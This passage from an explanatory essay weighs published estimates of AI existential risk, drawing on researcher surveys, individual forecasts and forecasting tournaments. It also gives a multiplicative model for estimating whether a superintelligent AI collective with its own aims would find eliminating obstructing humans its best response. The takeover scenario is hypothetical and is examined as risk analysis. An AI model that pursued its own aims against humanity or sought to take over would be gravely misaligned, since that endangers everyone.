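The best-known figures come from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Alexander cites the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A researcher who expected AI to rule over a healthy population of humans could give that answer while thinking extinction very unlikely.

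Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised this framing when AI Impacts published the previous survey. In that survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Frightened researchers might also have been more likely to reply, but this probably doesn't explain much of the result. The journal version, which covers 2,778 researchers, found that most groups replied at similar rates. However, researchers who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

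Individuals' estimates also cover different outcomes and time periods. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an estimate for the next decade by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In 2023, Christiano separately estimated the chances of an AI takeover and of most humans dying because of one, and warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

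Panels of forecasters give much lower probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. The table gives each group's median answer.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | At least 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Not stated | Any severe loss of control |
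| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Extinction |
| Alexander, 2023 | 33% | AI causes human extinction | Not stated | Extinction |
| Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI kills everyone | Not stated | Extinction |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takes over | Not stated | Takeover |
| Christiano, 2023 | 11% | Most humans die because of an AI takeover | Within ten years of powerful AI | Takeover with mass death |
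| Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated | Unclear |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Extinction |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Extinction |

None of these figures gives the probability that a collective of AI agents would decide to eliminate humanity. The extinction figures can include extinction caused by people who use AI to make weapons, or by industry that poisons the planet as a by-product. The takeover figures include takeovers in which nobody dies. Christiano's two estimates come closest, since together they imply that about half of all takeovers would kill most people, but they don't separate deliberate killing from side effects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction separately from the collapse of civilisation, and more surveys should do the same.

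### Why long discussion doesn't bring people together

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent months exchanging arguments and still disagreed. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried half were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Weeks of reading and debate didn't change either group's estimate much. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

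The two groups then looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers might change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, so their disagreement was not mainly about the next few years. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

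Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how fast the world can change and how far to trust an argument about something that has never happened. The sceptics needed very strong evidence before expecting such a break with history within a century. The worried group gave more weight to arguments that a more intelligent rival would be dangerous.

People's work and friends may also influence their estimates. Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk mostly worry about it already, and that this probably biases him in ways he can't fully correct. Superforecasters may have the opposite bias, because they earned their reputations on questions where it is usually correct to predict no dramatic change.

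That habit has already misled them about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to trust both groups less about AI's abilities, especially the superforecasters, but it is little evidence of whether AI would want to kill anyone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asks experts and the public for forecasts every month, which should show more clearly who is good at predicting AI's abilities and effects, though nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction in the same way.

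### Whether the numbers only express moods

Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Carlsmith writes in a footnote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base policy on these estimates. A car insurer can estimate the risk of a crash from millions of past drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Nobody has records of earlier superintelligent collectives or a tested theory of how they behave, so a figure such as 10% has neither kind of support, even though it looks like the insurer's. Governments also have to choose among many possible dangers, and the essay gives alien invasion as an example of one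 they spend little time on.

Carlsmith replies that whatever we do about AI amounts to a bet on how dangerous it is, even if we refuse to give a number. A company that builds a superintelligent collective, for example, is betting that the risk is low enough. Words can also hide a disagreement, as when two officials both call a risk "significant" but one means 1% and the other 30%.

For some decisions a very rough number is enough. Suppose that delaying a superintelligent collective would cost society 1 unit, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and that the delay would halve its probability, p. The delay is worthwhile if:

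0.5 × p × 1,000 > 1, so p > 0.2%

Hubinger, Alexander and the typical superforecaster would all favour the delay, despite their very different estimates. Only the sceptics at 0.12% would oppose it. But if the catastrophe were 20 times as bad as the delay, the delay would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 10%, and whether Carlsmith favoured it could depend on his mood. The objection is therefore strongest against policies that make sense only if the risk lies in a narrow range. It is also a good reason to distrust anyone who quotes a figure without a range.

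### An estimate you can make yourself

Since no published figure answers the question about a superintelligent collective, a reader who wants one has to build it. The five parts of the claim can serve as premises. Choose a date, such as 2100, give each part a probability on the assumption that the earlier parts are true, and multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The inputs below are only examples, which you can replace with your own. The last column shows how the answer changes when one input goes from low to high and the others stay at their middle values.

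| Part of the claim | Low | Middle | High | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A superintelligent collective exists | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.7% to 2.9% |
| 2. It has aims of its own | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3% to 3.9% |
| 3. Humans obstruct those aims | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3% to 3.9% |
| 4. Elimination is its best response | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3% to 16% |
| 5. It is able to carry this out | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.6% to 3.1% |

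The middle inputs give about 2.6%. The low ones together give about 0.03%, and the high ones about 46%.

The fifth input should be fairly high even if you think humanity would be hard to defeat. An attack that would probably fail is seldom anyone's best response, so assuming part four is true already means assuming that the collective has a good chance of winning. If you then lower the fifth input because you doubt the collective could win, you count that doubt twice and get too low an answer.

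The formula also covers only one collective. If there were ten, each with an independent 1% chance of eliminating humanity, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10%. Rivalry among them might lower that figure if some protected us, or raise it if they fought over the Earth.

With these inputs, part four matters most by far. Its range is wide because the collective's best choice can depend on differences of a few hundredths in its prospects, and no experiment has tested that choice. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc gives a reason to choose a low figure. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, yet they rarely try to destroy one another, so a forecast of destruction needs a specific account of how a conflict would lead to it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries hold back because they fear what their rivals could do to them, and that humans might be unable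 to frighten a vastly more powerful AI. If you find that reply convincing, you will want a higher figure.

You can find which input matters most in your own estimate by dividing the highest figure you would accept for each part by the lowest. In the table, the result is 60 for part four, 3 for parts two and three, and less than 2 for the others. If you are instead fairly sure that part four lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but would accept anything from 0.05 to 0.9 for part two, your estimate depends mainly on whether a crowd of AI agents would have aims of its own.
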